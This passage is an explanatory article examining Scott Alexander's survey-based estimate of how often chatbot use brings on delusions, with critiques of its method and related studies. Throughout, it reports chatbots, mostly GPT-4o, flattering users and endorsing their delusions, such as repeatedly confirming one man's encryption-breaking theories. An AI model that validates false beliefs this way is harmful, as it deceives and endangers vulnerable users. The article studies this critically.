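# Scott Alexander's "In Search Of AI Psychosis": a survey estimate of how often chatbots bring on delusions

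## What the post set out to measure, and what was known in 2025

"AI psychosis" is the popular name for delusions or psychosis that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis. On 26 August 2025, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the essay *In Search Of AI Psychosis* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He estimated that about 1 person in 10,000 develops it each year on a loose definition, and about 1 in 100,000 on a strict one. The figures come from a survey of 4,156 of the blog's readers about people close to them. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast released an audio version under the same title on 2 September.

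The loose rate counts every case respondents reported, while the strict rate counts only people with no known risk factor who became fully psychotic. In a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, the loose rate comes to 34,000 new cases a year and the strict rate to 3,400. Alexander argues that chatbots mostly strengthen delusions or odd tendencies a person already had, and only rarely trigger delusions in someone who had none.

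### The terms

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. Its symptoms include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thought, and its causes include schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and the use of certain drugs. A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds against clear evidence and that their culture does not share. Alexander explains that someone who believes demons are attacking them is delusional, unless they come from a place where many people believe this of themselves. Psychiatrists then treat the belief as religion.

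Delusions about chatbots take familiar forms. McGill University's examples include the beliefs that a foreign intelligence agency controls ChatGPT and uses it to spy on the user, that Gemini is writing messages meant for one special person, and that the user has discovered a world-changing scientific theory, which the chatbot can help finish. The reported cases consist mostly of beliefs like these. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether psychiatry should recognize a separate condition, notes that hallucinations and thought disorder are less typical, and that some clinicians therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

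Counting cases is complicated because a man who thinks his chatbot has become conscious, but who goes to work, sleeps and talks sensibly about everything else, may have a delusion or may just have a strange opinion. Alexander calls someone who holds an eccentric theory but otherwise functions normally a crackpot, and much of the difference between his two rates depends on whether crackpots are included.

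Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, with racing thoughts, inflated self-esteem and very little sleep. It is the defining feature of bipolar disorder, and severe episodes often include delusions. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. It arises because companies tune their chatbots partly on people's ratings of the replies, and people prefer praise to criticism.

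Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a period, usually a year. Prevalence is the share of the population that has the condition at a given time or over a given period. For a stable, rare condition, prevalence equals incidence multiplied by average duration. Suppose that ten residents of a town of 100,000 fall ill each year, which is Alexander's loose rate. If an episode lasts three months, two or three residents are ill on an average day, or about 1 in 40,000. If it lasts five years, the number ill on any day eventually levels off at about fifty, or 1 in 2,000. The prevalence is twenty times higher in the second case, although the incidence is the same.

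Alexander's figures are yearly incidences, although people often quote them as prevalences. The confusion has some basis in the essay, where Alexander first asks how to turn the survey answers "into a prevalence" and a few sentences later treats the result as a yearly incidence, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. The survey asked whether anyone close to the respondent had shown signs of AI psychosis, which includes people who had since recovered. Nobody in the summer of 2025 had good data on how long these episodes last, so his figures don't show how many people are ill at any one moment.

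### What anyone knew by August 2025

The hypothesis that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis came before the cases. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis*, recalls that the warning sounded speculative at the time. In a later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard writes that his concern in 2023 was based only on speculation.

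By July 2025, chatbot users, their relatives and journalists had sent him enough material, mostly anecdotes, for a follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025). He proposed a feedback loop driven by sycophancy, in which a user prone to psychosis offers a slightly improbable thought, the chatbot confirms it, and the user comes back with something a little stronger, until the belief becomes a delusion.

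In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard extended the idea to mania and tested it. He opened a new account on the free version of ChatGPT and posed as someone at least mildly manic. ChatGPT praised his energy, kept up as he jumped between subjects, and helped him draft a flirtatious text message to a waitress who had served his family at dinner. It also gave him a name and a sales pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. When he dropped the act and asked whether it could see the problem, it said yes and listed the risks accurately. Østergaard concedes that this was a single conversation, held to prove a point, and that he may have led the chatbot on. He showed that ChatGPT would play along with a manic user, but a healthy psychiatrist's transcript cannot show whether playing along makes anyone ill.

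The public heard about AI psychosis from the press. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the order of events: a Reddit thread in April 2025, a *Rolling Stone* article in May, several *Futurism* articles in June, and then coverage by *Time*, CBS, *The Guardian* and others.

One of the best-documented cases is Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter. *The New York Times* investigated his case, and an Ars Technica article reposted by Andrew Pam, *With AI chatbots, Big Tech is moving fast and breaking people* (2025), summarises the newspaper's findings. Over three weeks, Brooks spent 300 hours convinced that he had discovered formulas that could break encryption and build levitation machines. In a conversation that ran to a million words, he asked the chatbot more than fifty times to check whether his ideas were real, and each time it told him they were. The case closely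 fits Østergaard's loop, including the user's repeated search for an objection that a friend would probably have raised on the first day.

The wave of stories began at almost the same time as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into trouble with an update. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then talked to, and users quickly complained that it flattered them constantly. Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, having found that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. In a 4 August article on ChatGPT's design, quoted by Dazed, the company admitted that it doesn't "always get it right".

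The bad update cannot account for the whole wave, because it was in use for only a few days and Brooks's conversation alone lasted three weeks. GPT-4o was also sycophantic in its ordinary form. In the spring and summer of 2025, ChatGPT's audience was growing fast, and newspapers gave worried relatives a name for what they were seeing. Some later evidence does fit the view that the update caused the wave. Of the 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 68.1% involved ChatGPT, though it was also the market leader. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of American hospital records, found many cases after the release of GPT-4o, though its design cannot establish causation.

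Clinicians had also begun to report cases. On 11 August the psychiatrist Keith Sakata wrote, in a post that Dazed reproduces, that he had seen twelve people in hospital that year "after losing touch with reality because of AI". In July twelve doctors and other experts had published *Delusions by design?*, with Hamilton Morrin of King's College London as first author. They argued that chatbots may mirror, validate or amplify delusional content, particularly in already vulnerable users.

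None of this gives a rate. Sakata's twelve patients can't be converted into one because nobody knows how many chatbot users live in the area his hospital serves, or how many of the twelve would have fallen ill that year anyway. The press cases are even harder to use. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025. If journalists had described eighty cases among them, and those were all the cases, the rate would be 1 in 10 million users. If journalists had found only one case in every thousand, it would be 1 in 10,000. The same articles could therefore reflect either a very rare event or a public health problem. With so many users, some will also have a first psychotic episode by coincidence in the weeks when they start using ChatGPT.

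Academic psychiatry did not seem close to producing an estimate either. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes growing anecdotes and little evidence. Østergaard called for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments on mechanism. These would help establish whether the effect is real and how it works, but they could not show how common it is because none of them samples a population.

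Two weeks after Alexander's essay, the topic page *LLM-Induced Psychosis* (2025) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, still listed it as unclear whether chatbots cause the condition, speed up existing delusions, or do neither. In December, Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that the number of cases seemed small, "although no one really knows". In August 2026, *An Echo Chamber of One* still called the scale of the problem unclear.

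### Three questions, and how sure Alexander was

Alexander opens by asking how common AI psychosis is, and whether chatbots are driving people mad or "just catching the attention of people who were crazy already". He also asks how a conversation could bring on psychosis if psychosis is a biological disease. He suggests that, on that view, chatbot-induced psychosis sounds like the same kind of mistake as "chatbot-induced diabetes".

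The questions depend on one another. Some people with schizophrenia who use chatbots will build them into their delusions, as earlier patients did with television and the internet. A count that includes these people measures how often chatbots feature in psychosis, but it is little help in estimating how many people would be well if chatbots did not exist. Alexander therefore gives two rates, and with the strict one he tries to count only people who were not already ill and whom a chatbot might have made ill.

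The puzzle about biology particularly affects how to interpret the strict rate of 1 in 100,000. If conversation cannot bring on psychosis, then the people in the strict group must have had a hidden vulnerability or fallen ill by coincidence, and the rate reflects what their friends didn't know about them. Alexander responds with precedents rather than laboratory evidence, looking for cases in which ideas passed from one person to another and had a similar effect. His examples include a hoax on Russian television, the QAnon conspiracy theory, and *folie à deux*, a rare psychiatric condition in which one person takes on another's delusions.

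Alexander describes the essay as an "exploration of possible analogies and precedents rather than a strongly-held thesis". He is somewhat more confident about his figure for how often chatbots bring on delusions, which he introduces as the one answer he might have. Still, he claims only an "order-of-magnitude estimate", which he offers because nobody else had yet tried to study the condition.

An order-of-magnitude estimate aims to get the right power of ten, so the loose rate of 1 in 10,000 would count as a success if the true value were anywhere between roughly 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000. The loose and strict rates differ by a factor of ten, so the choice of definition changes the answer by about the full width of that range. Quoting "1 in 10,000" without saying which cases it includes therefore omits as much information as leaving out the margin of error.

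Alexander also put most of the survey data online, leaving out only the answers of people who did not want theirs released. He wrote that readers who redid the analysis and got slightly different results should attribute the difference to those missing answers, but that if their results were very different, he had made a mistake and they should tell him.

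## How the survey produced a rate of 1 in 10,000

### Recruiting readers without telling them the subject

In mid-August 2025, Alexander announced a survey in one of his blog's weekly open discussion threads to find out how common "a certain thing" was. He didn't say what it was, because people who had encountered it would be more likely to respond and would inflate the count. Readers had to decide whether to take the survey before clicking the link, and by clicking they committed to finishing it and keeping its subject secret.

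Hiding the survey's subject brought in at least some people whom it would have put off. One respondent wrote afterwards that they had almost no interest in the subject and would certainly not have clicked if they had known what it was. Another had to look up the term. But readers could still open the survey, see the subject and leave, and the essay gives no figure for how many did. If most of those who left had nothing to report, people who knew of a case would be overrepresented among those who stayed.

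A blog's readers also differ from the general public, even if they know little about a survey in advance. In *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life*, an earlier defence of internet surveys, Alexander had called selection bias disastrous for a poll or census but tolerable in a test of whether two things are correlated. An estimate of incidence is much closer to a census. He told a sceptical reader in the open thread that he wanted only an order of magnitude and had "a couple of tricks for validating" it. The tricks were questions about twins and about people named Michael.

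### From 77 cases to a rate

The main question was whether anyone "close to you" had shown signs of AI psychosis. This included the respondent, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Of the 4,156 people who answered, 98.1% said no and 1.7%, or about 71 people, said yes. A few knew of more than one case, which brought the total to 77 cases.

Alexander then estimated how many people those 77 cases had occurred among. He had not asked respondents how many relatives and colleagues they had, so he assumed an average of fifty. He added the 100 friends and multiplied the resulting 150 by the 4,156 respondents to get 623,400 people. Dividing 77 by 623,400 gives 1 in 8,096, which he writes as 1 in 8,000. He took this as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for only "a year or so", and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

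Rounding the rate to 1 in 10,000 lowers the estimated number of cases by almost a fifth, from about 42,000 a year in the United States to 34,000. The difference hardly matters for an order of magnitude, but it is as large as some of the corrections that follow.

### The network scale-up method

Alexander's calculation is an informal version of the network scale-up method, which estimates the size of a group by asking people how many members of it they know. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) traces the method to the aftermath of the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. To estimate how many people had died, a researcher asked residents how many of the dead they had known. If one in a thousand of the residents' acquaintances had died, then about one in a thousand people in the city had died.

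Researchers have since used the method mostly for groups that ordinary surveys miss, such as drug users and sex workers. Respondents report on other people, so they don't have to admit to anything themselves. The method also suits AI psychosis, because people with delusions are unlikely to report that they are deluded, but a relative might.

If respondent *i* knows *yᵢ* members of the group and *dᵢ* people in all, the estimated share of the population in the group is the sum of the *yᵢ* divided by the sum of the *dᵢ*. Alexander's version sets every *dᵢ* to 150. According to Laga and colleagues, the method works well only if everyone is equally likely to know a member of the group, respondents know which of their contacts belong to it, and they can recall all those contacts in the time allowed. Real surveys commonly violate all three conditions.

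Specialists also estimate the denominator, the number of people respondents know, more carefully. *From hidden populations to social structure* (Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski, 2026) reviewed 301 studies. The usual procedure is to ask respondents how many people they know in various groups of known size, and to estimate from the answers how many people they know altogether. The method's inventors recommended at least twenty such groups. Later work favoured first names that each belong to 0.1% to 0.2% of the population, because people learn each other's names early and can accurately count the people they know with a rare one. The 1989 earthquake study instead used an average network size from earlier research, with a warning that the size "is not a constant". Alexander's figure of 150 resembles that older approach, but he added two groups of known size as a check.

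Alexander's survey focused on close contacts. Close friends are more likely than acquaintances to notice a breakdown, and Lubbers and colleagues cite evidence that a stricter definition of "knowing" someone can make estimates more accurate. But they think a stricter definition helps most with larger groups. For a very rare group, nearly everyone answers zero and the estimate becomes imprecise. In Alexander's survey, 98% of respondents answered no, so the result depends entirely on the other seventy or so.

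### The twins and the Michaels

To test the method, Alexander asked respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin, and how many were named Michael. Assuming each respondent had 150 such contacts, he estimated that 0.3% of people have an identical twin and 1.2% are named Michael. The known figures are 0.4% for identical twins and, in the United States, 1.3% for Michaels. Alexander was surprised by how closely his estimates matched them.

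The match between the expected and reported numbers of Michaels is evidence for the denominator. If respondents had considered only 75 people each, the survey would have found about half the expected number. Chance is not a serious problem either, because 1.2% of 623,400 people is roughly 7,500 Michaels.

But two groups are far fewer than twenty, and Michael is about ten times as common as the names that specialists prefer. Because Michael is a man's name, the estimate also depends on how many of the respondents' contacts were men. If two-thirds were, about 1.7% of the contacts should be Michaels, and a count equal to 1.2% of 150 would mean that the average circle held about 104 people, not 150. A well-chosen set of names would balance men's names with women's. Some respondents abroad also counted a Miguel or a Mikael, while others may have counted only the English spelling. Alexander asked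 whether respondents were American so that he could adjust for this.

The twin figures, 0.3% against 0.4%, are rounded to one significant digit, so the unrounded figures could show anything from a perfect match to a shortfall of more than 40%. Laga and colleagues note that a large percentage of twins had not told some of the people they knew that they were twins. The twin count could therefore fall short even if the circle of 150 were exactly right.

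The table below shows how much the rate changes with different assumptions about the circle, and how much it could vary by chance. Only the first row is Alexander's calculation.

| Assumption | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 150 close contacts, before rounding to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100 close contacts | 1 in 5,400 |
| 250 close contacts | 1 in 13,500 |
| 138 close contacts, which makes the Michael count match | 1 in 7,500 |
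| 113 close contacts, which makes the twin count match | 1 in 6,100 |
| 150 close contacts, with a 95% range for chance | 1 in 6,500 to 1 in 10,300 |

The last row treats the 77 cases as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare events that occur independently of one another. It assumes that the size of the circle is known exactly, so the true range should be wider. *Estimating population size using the network scale up method*, a 2013 statistics paper, treats each person's network size as random, which carries the uncertainty about it into the final estimate. Still, every row of the table is within a factor of two of 1 in 10,000, so uncertainty about the size of the circle would not by itself change Alexander's order of magnitude.

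### Whether friends can recognise psychosis

The checks on Michaels and twins cannot show whether respondents are good at recognising psychosis, because a person's name and having a twin are plain facts. If respondents wrongly applied the label to just one in every 10,000 of their contacts, that would produce 62 false cases, most of the 77. The same error rate would change the number of Michaels by less than 1%.

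The label was also unclear to some respondents. The survey linked to explanations of the term, but one link did not work for some readers. One respondent complained of having no idea what a case would look like, whereas they would recognise chicken pox. Alexander read the respondents' descriptions and found that 6 of the 66 clear ones did not really seem psychotic. Removing the same share from the 77 would lower the rate to about 1 in 8,900.

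Memory probably inflates the count too. According to Laga and colleagues, researchers have found that people tend to report too many members of small groups and too few of large ones. A breakdown is memorable, so a respondent may report one even if the person is an old classmate well outside the closest 100, but wouldn't count an equally distant Michael. If respondents searched 140 people for Michaels but effectively searched 250 for psychosis, the right figure would be the table's 1 in 13,500, although the Michael check would still appear accurate.

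Missed cases would make the estimate too low. Alexander accepts that some people become psychotic without their friends knowing, so he limits his claim to psychosis "severe enough to be noticeable to friends". The survey could have missed many cases. In one study that Laga and colleagues cite, people with HIV reported that only 49% of their relatives knew of their condition. If respondents had heard of only half the cases around them, the true rate would be about 1 in 4,000. A full psychotic episode is harder to hide from family than an infection, but people can easily hide a conviction about quantum physics that they share only with ChatGPT.

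Isolation adds to the undercount. Lubbers and colleagues describe "degree ratio bias", which arises when members of a group know more or fewer people than average. Alexander pictures a typical sufferer as an introvert whose chatbot supplies most of their social life. Few people would count such a person as a close friend, so a survey that asks about friends will tend to miss them. If people with AI psychosis have half as many close contacts as average, the survey finds half as many of them as it should. Asking about twins and Michaels would not reveal this bias, because they have ordinary numbers of friends.

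### Whose friends they are

Alexander concedes that his readers are unrepresentative but cannot tell whether this raises or lowers the estimate. They use AI more than most people and are more willing to entertain their own speculative ideas, which might put them at greater risk. They are also richer and better educated, and most understand AI too well to think a chatbot is infallible. He calls the overall effect "a wash", and adds that their friends and relatives should be more like the general public.

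The last point is his best, since most of the people in the denominator have never read the blog. But friends resemble one another. The scale-up method's term for this problem is a barrier effect, and Laga and colleagues give the example of researchers who interviewed only people in Florida and got an unusually high estimate of the national HIV rate. A survey of people who work in AI, or who often talk about it, could be biased in the same way. Heavy chatbot use among their friends would make the estimate too high for the general public of 2025, while scepticism about chatbots among those friends would make it too low. The survey measures neither effect.

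Alexander reports that he analysed Americans and non-Americans separately and found no difference. With 77 cases, he could have detected only a large one. Even if the cases had divided evenly between two groups of equal size, the rate in one could have been one and a half times the rate in the other without the difference being distinguishable from chance. The non-Americans were also not a representative sample of the rest of the world. Almost three-quarters of the people who answered the blog's 2025 reader survey lived in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. The estimate may hold for rich English-speaking countries but be too high or too low for India.

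Alexander's remaining worry is that respondents might share friends, so that he counted some cases twice. He thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because his readers come from all over the world. Double counting would leave the rate the same on average, because a person with two friends in the survey is counted twice in the denominator whether or not they fall ill, and twice in the numerator if they do. But it would make the estimate less precise. If the 77 reports described only 50 different people, the range due to chance would widen to about 1 in 6,100 to 1 in 10,900. Overlap would raise the rate only if the people who fell ill were unusually well known among readers, as a prominent member of the blog's community might be.

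### The year, the users and the relapses

The essay converts the count of cases to a yearly rate in one sentence, and that step may contain the largest error. The question covered anyone who had ever shown signs of AI psychosis. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost 33 months before the survey. If the 77 cases had built up evenly over that time, the yearly rate would be about 1 in 22,000, less than half of Alexander's figure.

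The cases probably did not build up evenly. ChatGPT had far fewer users in 2023, and most of the publicised cases date from 2025, so "a year or so" is a reasonable guess at the period in which most of them occurred. The true period could be shorter. If nearly all 77 people had fallen ill in the six months before the survey, the rate of new cases would have been about 1 in 4,000 a year. Asking respondents for the month each case began would have settled the matter.

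The denominator also includes everyone close to the respondents, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. This is correct for estimating the share of a population that falls ill each year, which is what Alexander wanted, but it understates the risk to users. If half of those 623,400 people used chatbots, the rate among users would be about 1 in 4,000. The estimate is also specific to the summer of 2025, because the rate per person will rise as more people take up chatbots, even if the risk to each user stays the same.

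Alexander's 77 cases also include people with a long history of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder whose latest episode happened to involve a chatbot. Their episodes count as new cases of AI psychosis in the popular sense, but a clinician would call many of them relapses. Respondents mentioned an existing psychotic illness in 19 of the 66 clear descriptions. Leaving out the same share of the 77 cases would lower the rate to about 1 in 11,400.

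Most of these corrections are modest on their own, and many would partly cancel out, but two in the same direction can change the estimate substantially. With 250 effective contacts and 33 months of exposure, the rate falls to about 1 in 37,000 a year. With the smaller circle that the twin count implies, and half of all cases hidden from friends, it rises to about 1 in 3,000. Both results are at or just outside the range covered by an order-of-magnitude estimate of 1 in 10,000. The corrections that would lower the rate are somewhat better supported, because ChatGPT's release date is known and people's tendency to overcount small groups is well documented, whereas nobody has measured how many cases friends miss.

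Anyone can use the public file to recount the reported cases or try a different circle size, but the file can't show whether a respondent's friend was really psychotic or how many other cases went unnoticed. A later copy of the essay on Astral Codex Ten has the same figures and no correction. In *Links For September 2025* (2025), one of the blog's regular collections of links, Alexander discussed Steven Adler's search for a rise in psychosis in emergency-room data, which had found no change. Alexander replied that nobody reasonable had expected an effect large enough to show up there, and he did not revise his estimate.

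## Whether chatbots trigger delusions or amplify them

Alexander's loose rate counts both people whose delusions a chatbot triggered and people whose existing delusions or tendencies it amplified. He argues that amplification is much more common, and tries to explain how it could still occasionally lead to full psychosis.

### How an odd idea could become psychosis

In 1991 the performance artist Sergey Kuryokhin argued on Soviet television that Lenin had eaten so many mushrooms that he had turned into one. Many viewers believed him, and a group of Communist Party members asked their regional committee whether it was true.

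Alexander concludes that many people have no worked-out picture of the world that would rule out a strange claim. They reject it because it sounds absurd and other people would laugh at them, so a respectable source that takes it seriously can change their minds. Some users treat a chatbot as such a source. They discount a drinking companion's claim that they are a genius, but may believe the same praise from a machine they consider perfectly rational.

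The exception that psychiatrists make for widely shared beliefs also covers QAnon, whose followers believe that liberal elites molest children to extract an immortality serum from their blood. It doesn't cover the private theories that chatbots help users develop. Alexander points out that a thousand people whom social media persuades of the same bizarre story would therefore not be psychotic, while a thousand people whom chatbots persuade of a different story each might all be. He wonders whether this is a real difference or "an accounting convention".

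Many people also hold eccentric theories that hardly anyone hears about. One of Alexander's relatives, who is happily married and retired from a successful business, thinks the usual theory of evolution cannot work and has patched it with ideas from quantum mechanics. After years of apparent inactivity, he is working on the theory again, and chatbots seem to be involved. If Alexander had known him less well, he would have blamed the chatbot for the theory. A newer friend answering the survey could easily make that mistake and report a long-standing crackpot as a new case.

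Alexander uses bipolar disorder to explain how a crackpot might become psychotic. Most people are more tired after a sleepless night, but a few become less tired, sleep even less the next night, and spiral into mania. Lost sleep is both a symptom and a cause of mania. He suggests that delusions may work the same way in some people. A man who decides he is the Messiah becomes excited and stops sleeping, which muddles his thinking and makes him more delusional.

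To explain how conversation could bring on a biological disease, Alexander proposes that a chatbot makes someone's beliefs a little stranger, which in a predisposed person starts a loop of excitement and lost sleep that leads to psychosis. The same small change in beliefs might leave one user with an odd theory and put another in hospital. The idea is plausible, but Alexander has no data on how many people have such a predisposition.

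### Folie à deux with a machine

In a typical case of *folie à deux*, one person has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and the other lives with them, rarely talks to anyone else, and gradually adopts their delusion. Separating them usually cures the second person. Alexander compares this to an introvert who talks mostly to a chatbot, although here neither party has to be ill at the start. The user suggests a strange idea, the chatbot reflects it back "slightly stronger", and this repeats until both treat it as true. Most friends would instead disagree or politely end the conversation.

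From these analogies he derives four types of case:

- People who were already psychotic, whom chatbots help to "be psychotic more effectively".
- People with a mild tendency towards odd theories, which chatbots strengthen until others notice.
- People with a very weak tendency at most, which would never have surfaced if a chatbot had not kept repeating their weirdest ideas to them.
- A small number of people whose beliefs became only a little odder at first, but who then had a full manic episode and became psychotic.

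The claim that chatbots mostly amplify delusions depends partly on how one describes the third type. If a tendency would never have surfaced without the chatbot, the chatbot triggered the belief for practical purposes.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison a month before Alexander's essay. Alexander emphasises isolation and the loss of other people's opinions, while Dohnány and colleagues give more weight to biases in both the user and the chatbot. People prefer information that supports what they already believe, and a sycophantic chatbot provides it. The chatbot also adapts to the conversation so far, so a suspicion the user has voiced influences every later reply. Dohnány and colleagues expect people prone to psychosis to be at greater risk, because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

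The researchers tested the loop in a simulation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, with five levels of paranoia. A second copy played a chatbot in six styles, some inquisitive and some designed to reinforce paranoia. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Over 300 short conversations, each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message, with a coefficient of 0.365 from chatbot to user and 0.524 from user to chatbot. However, no human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia. The simulation shows that such a loop can arise in text, but not that it can make a person lose touch with reality.

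Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object to the comparison with *folie à deux* because the classic description requires one person who is truly ill and another who has merely absorbed an absurd belief. A chatbot cannot be ill, and many of the users have more wrong with them than an absorbed belief. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Dohnány and colleagues themselves wrote only that the loop "in the extreme" resembles a *folie à deux*.

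If the analogy holds, most users should recover once they stop talking to the chatbot, and they should have few symptoms apart from the delusion. Nobody has systematically tested the first prediction, but the second fits the reported cases, in which hallucinations and disorganised speech are uncommon.

### What the chat logs show

Real conversations provide better evidence on whether chatbots return users' ideas in a stronger form. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The researchers read samples, defined 28 types of message, such as a user expressing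 a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had a language model label every message.

At least 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and told them it had great implications. When one user speculated about stillness and machine consciousness, for example, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". This pattern is very close to what Alexander imagined. There was also some evidence that the chatbots matched users' feelings. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

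A chatbot that flatters a deluded user may still have no effect on the delusion. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested for such an effect in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using what appear to be the same 19 people's logs. They compared two statistical models of when a message would endorse a delusion. Both allowed users to influence the chatbot, and each party's earlier messages to influence its own later ones. Only one also allowed the chatbot to influence the user, and it fitted the data much better. The test statistic was 2,988, far above the roughly 8 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With so many messages, though, even a weak influence would produce a large statistic, so the estimated effect sizes are more informative.

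| Influence | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

The half-life is the number of turns before half of a message's influence fades. The last column converts the study's averages from log-odds. The immediate effect of a user's delusional message on the chatbot was strong but faded quickly, so the average is low. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest average effect on its own later ones, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

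These results support a loop, though a somewhat different one from Alexander's. In his version, the idea gains strength each time it passes between the user and the chatbot. In the logs, users gave the delusion sudden pushes and the chatbot kept it going, largely by staying consistent with its own earlier messages. The study labelled messages only as delusional or not, so it can't show whether each reply expressed the delusion more strongly than the message before it. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% for users.

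The labels were also imperfect. A majority of human raters agreed with the language model on only 67% of the user messages it marked as delusional. A more serious problem is that one message can predict another without causing it. If a user is becoming manic over several sleepless nights, that alone may make both sides of the conversation stranger. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the decisive experiment, deliberately drawing people into delusions, would be unethical.

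Everyone in the sample had already become delusional, so the logs can't show how often chatbot users become delusional. The researchers also had no logs from equally heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots flatter those users just as much, something about the user must explain much of the difference in outcome.

### Sixty cases and the strict rate

Alexander set aside six of the 66 clear descriptions because they did not seem psychotic, such as those of people who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner, and sorted the other 60 into four groups. The table adds the yearly rate each group would have if the loose rate were exactly 1 in 10,000.

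| Group | Cases | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Not previously psychotic, but had a major risk factor | 19 | 1 in 32,000 |
| No known risk factor, became a crackpot | 16 | 1 in 38,000 |
| No known risk factor, became fully psychotic | 6 | 1 in 100,000 |

The strict rate counts only the six cases in the last row. They are a tenth of the 60 cases, so the rate is a tenth of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Alexander calls these six the "nightmare scenario" and stresses how uncommon it was. But another 16 people with no known risk factor acquired strange beliefs after using a chatbot. Together, the two groups make up 22 of the 60 cases, or 37%. If their friends described them correctly, chatbots appear to have triggered over a third of the cases, though usually the result was milder than psychosis.

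Six cases is a very small number for estimating a national rate. A survey of this size could plausibly find six if the true average were anywhere between 2.2 and 13.1. Dividing the survey's 623,400 close contacts by those two figures gives a 95% range from about 1 in 280,000 to 1 in 48,000. This range accounts only for chance and assumes that Alexander classified every case correctly.

The essay doesn't mention a second person classifying the descriptions independently, which is the usual check on this kind of judgement. Moore and colleagues' raters had written definitions and the actual messages, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alexander had only a respondent's description of a friend. The strict rate would fall to 1 in 200,000 if he wrongly included three of the six, and rise to 1 in 67,000 if he wrongly put three others in different groups.

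"No known risk factor" also means only that the respondent didn't mention one. Alexander put a person in the risk group if the respondent volunteered that the person had problems before using the chatbot. Friends often don't know about a psychiatric diagnosis, drug use or a parent's schizophrenia, and those who do may not think to mention it. So some of the six were probably at higher risk than they appeared, which would make the strict rate too high.

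The breadth of the risk group has the opposite effect. The group includes people who used drugs that can cause psychosis, as well as people with post-traumatic stress disorder or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Most such people never become psychotic. A narrower definition would move some of the 19 out of this group, and those who became fully psychotic would then count towards the strict rate. If all 19 did, the strict rate would include 25 of the 60 cases, or 1 in 24,000. That is an upper limit, because Alexander doesn't say how many of the 19 became fully psychotic.

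Having a risk factor also doesn't mean that someone would have fallen ill anyway. A peanut allergy is a risk factor, but the peanut still causes the reaction. Some of the 19 people in the risk group, and even some of the 19 with an existing illness, might have stayed well for years without a chatbot. The strict rate excludes both groups, so it isn't an estimate of how many episodes chatbots cause.

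The figure is not a minimum either, because the six cases may include coincidences. Dohnány and colleagues put the share of people who will ever experience psychosis at about 3%. Spread evenly over sixty years of adult life, this is 1 person in 2,000 each year, or about 310 of the survey's 623,400 close contacts. If just 2% of them happened to be absorbed in a chatbot when they fell ill, and their friends blamed the chatbot, that would produce all six cases. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, there would probably be far more cases. This argument counts against a common effect, but hardly against one as rare as 1 in 100,000.

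### One patient, two possible groups

A published case shows how much Alexander's classification depends on what a friend knows. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She had depression and anxiety, and took the stimulant methylphenidate for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

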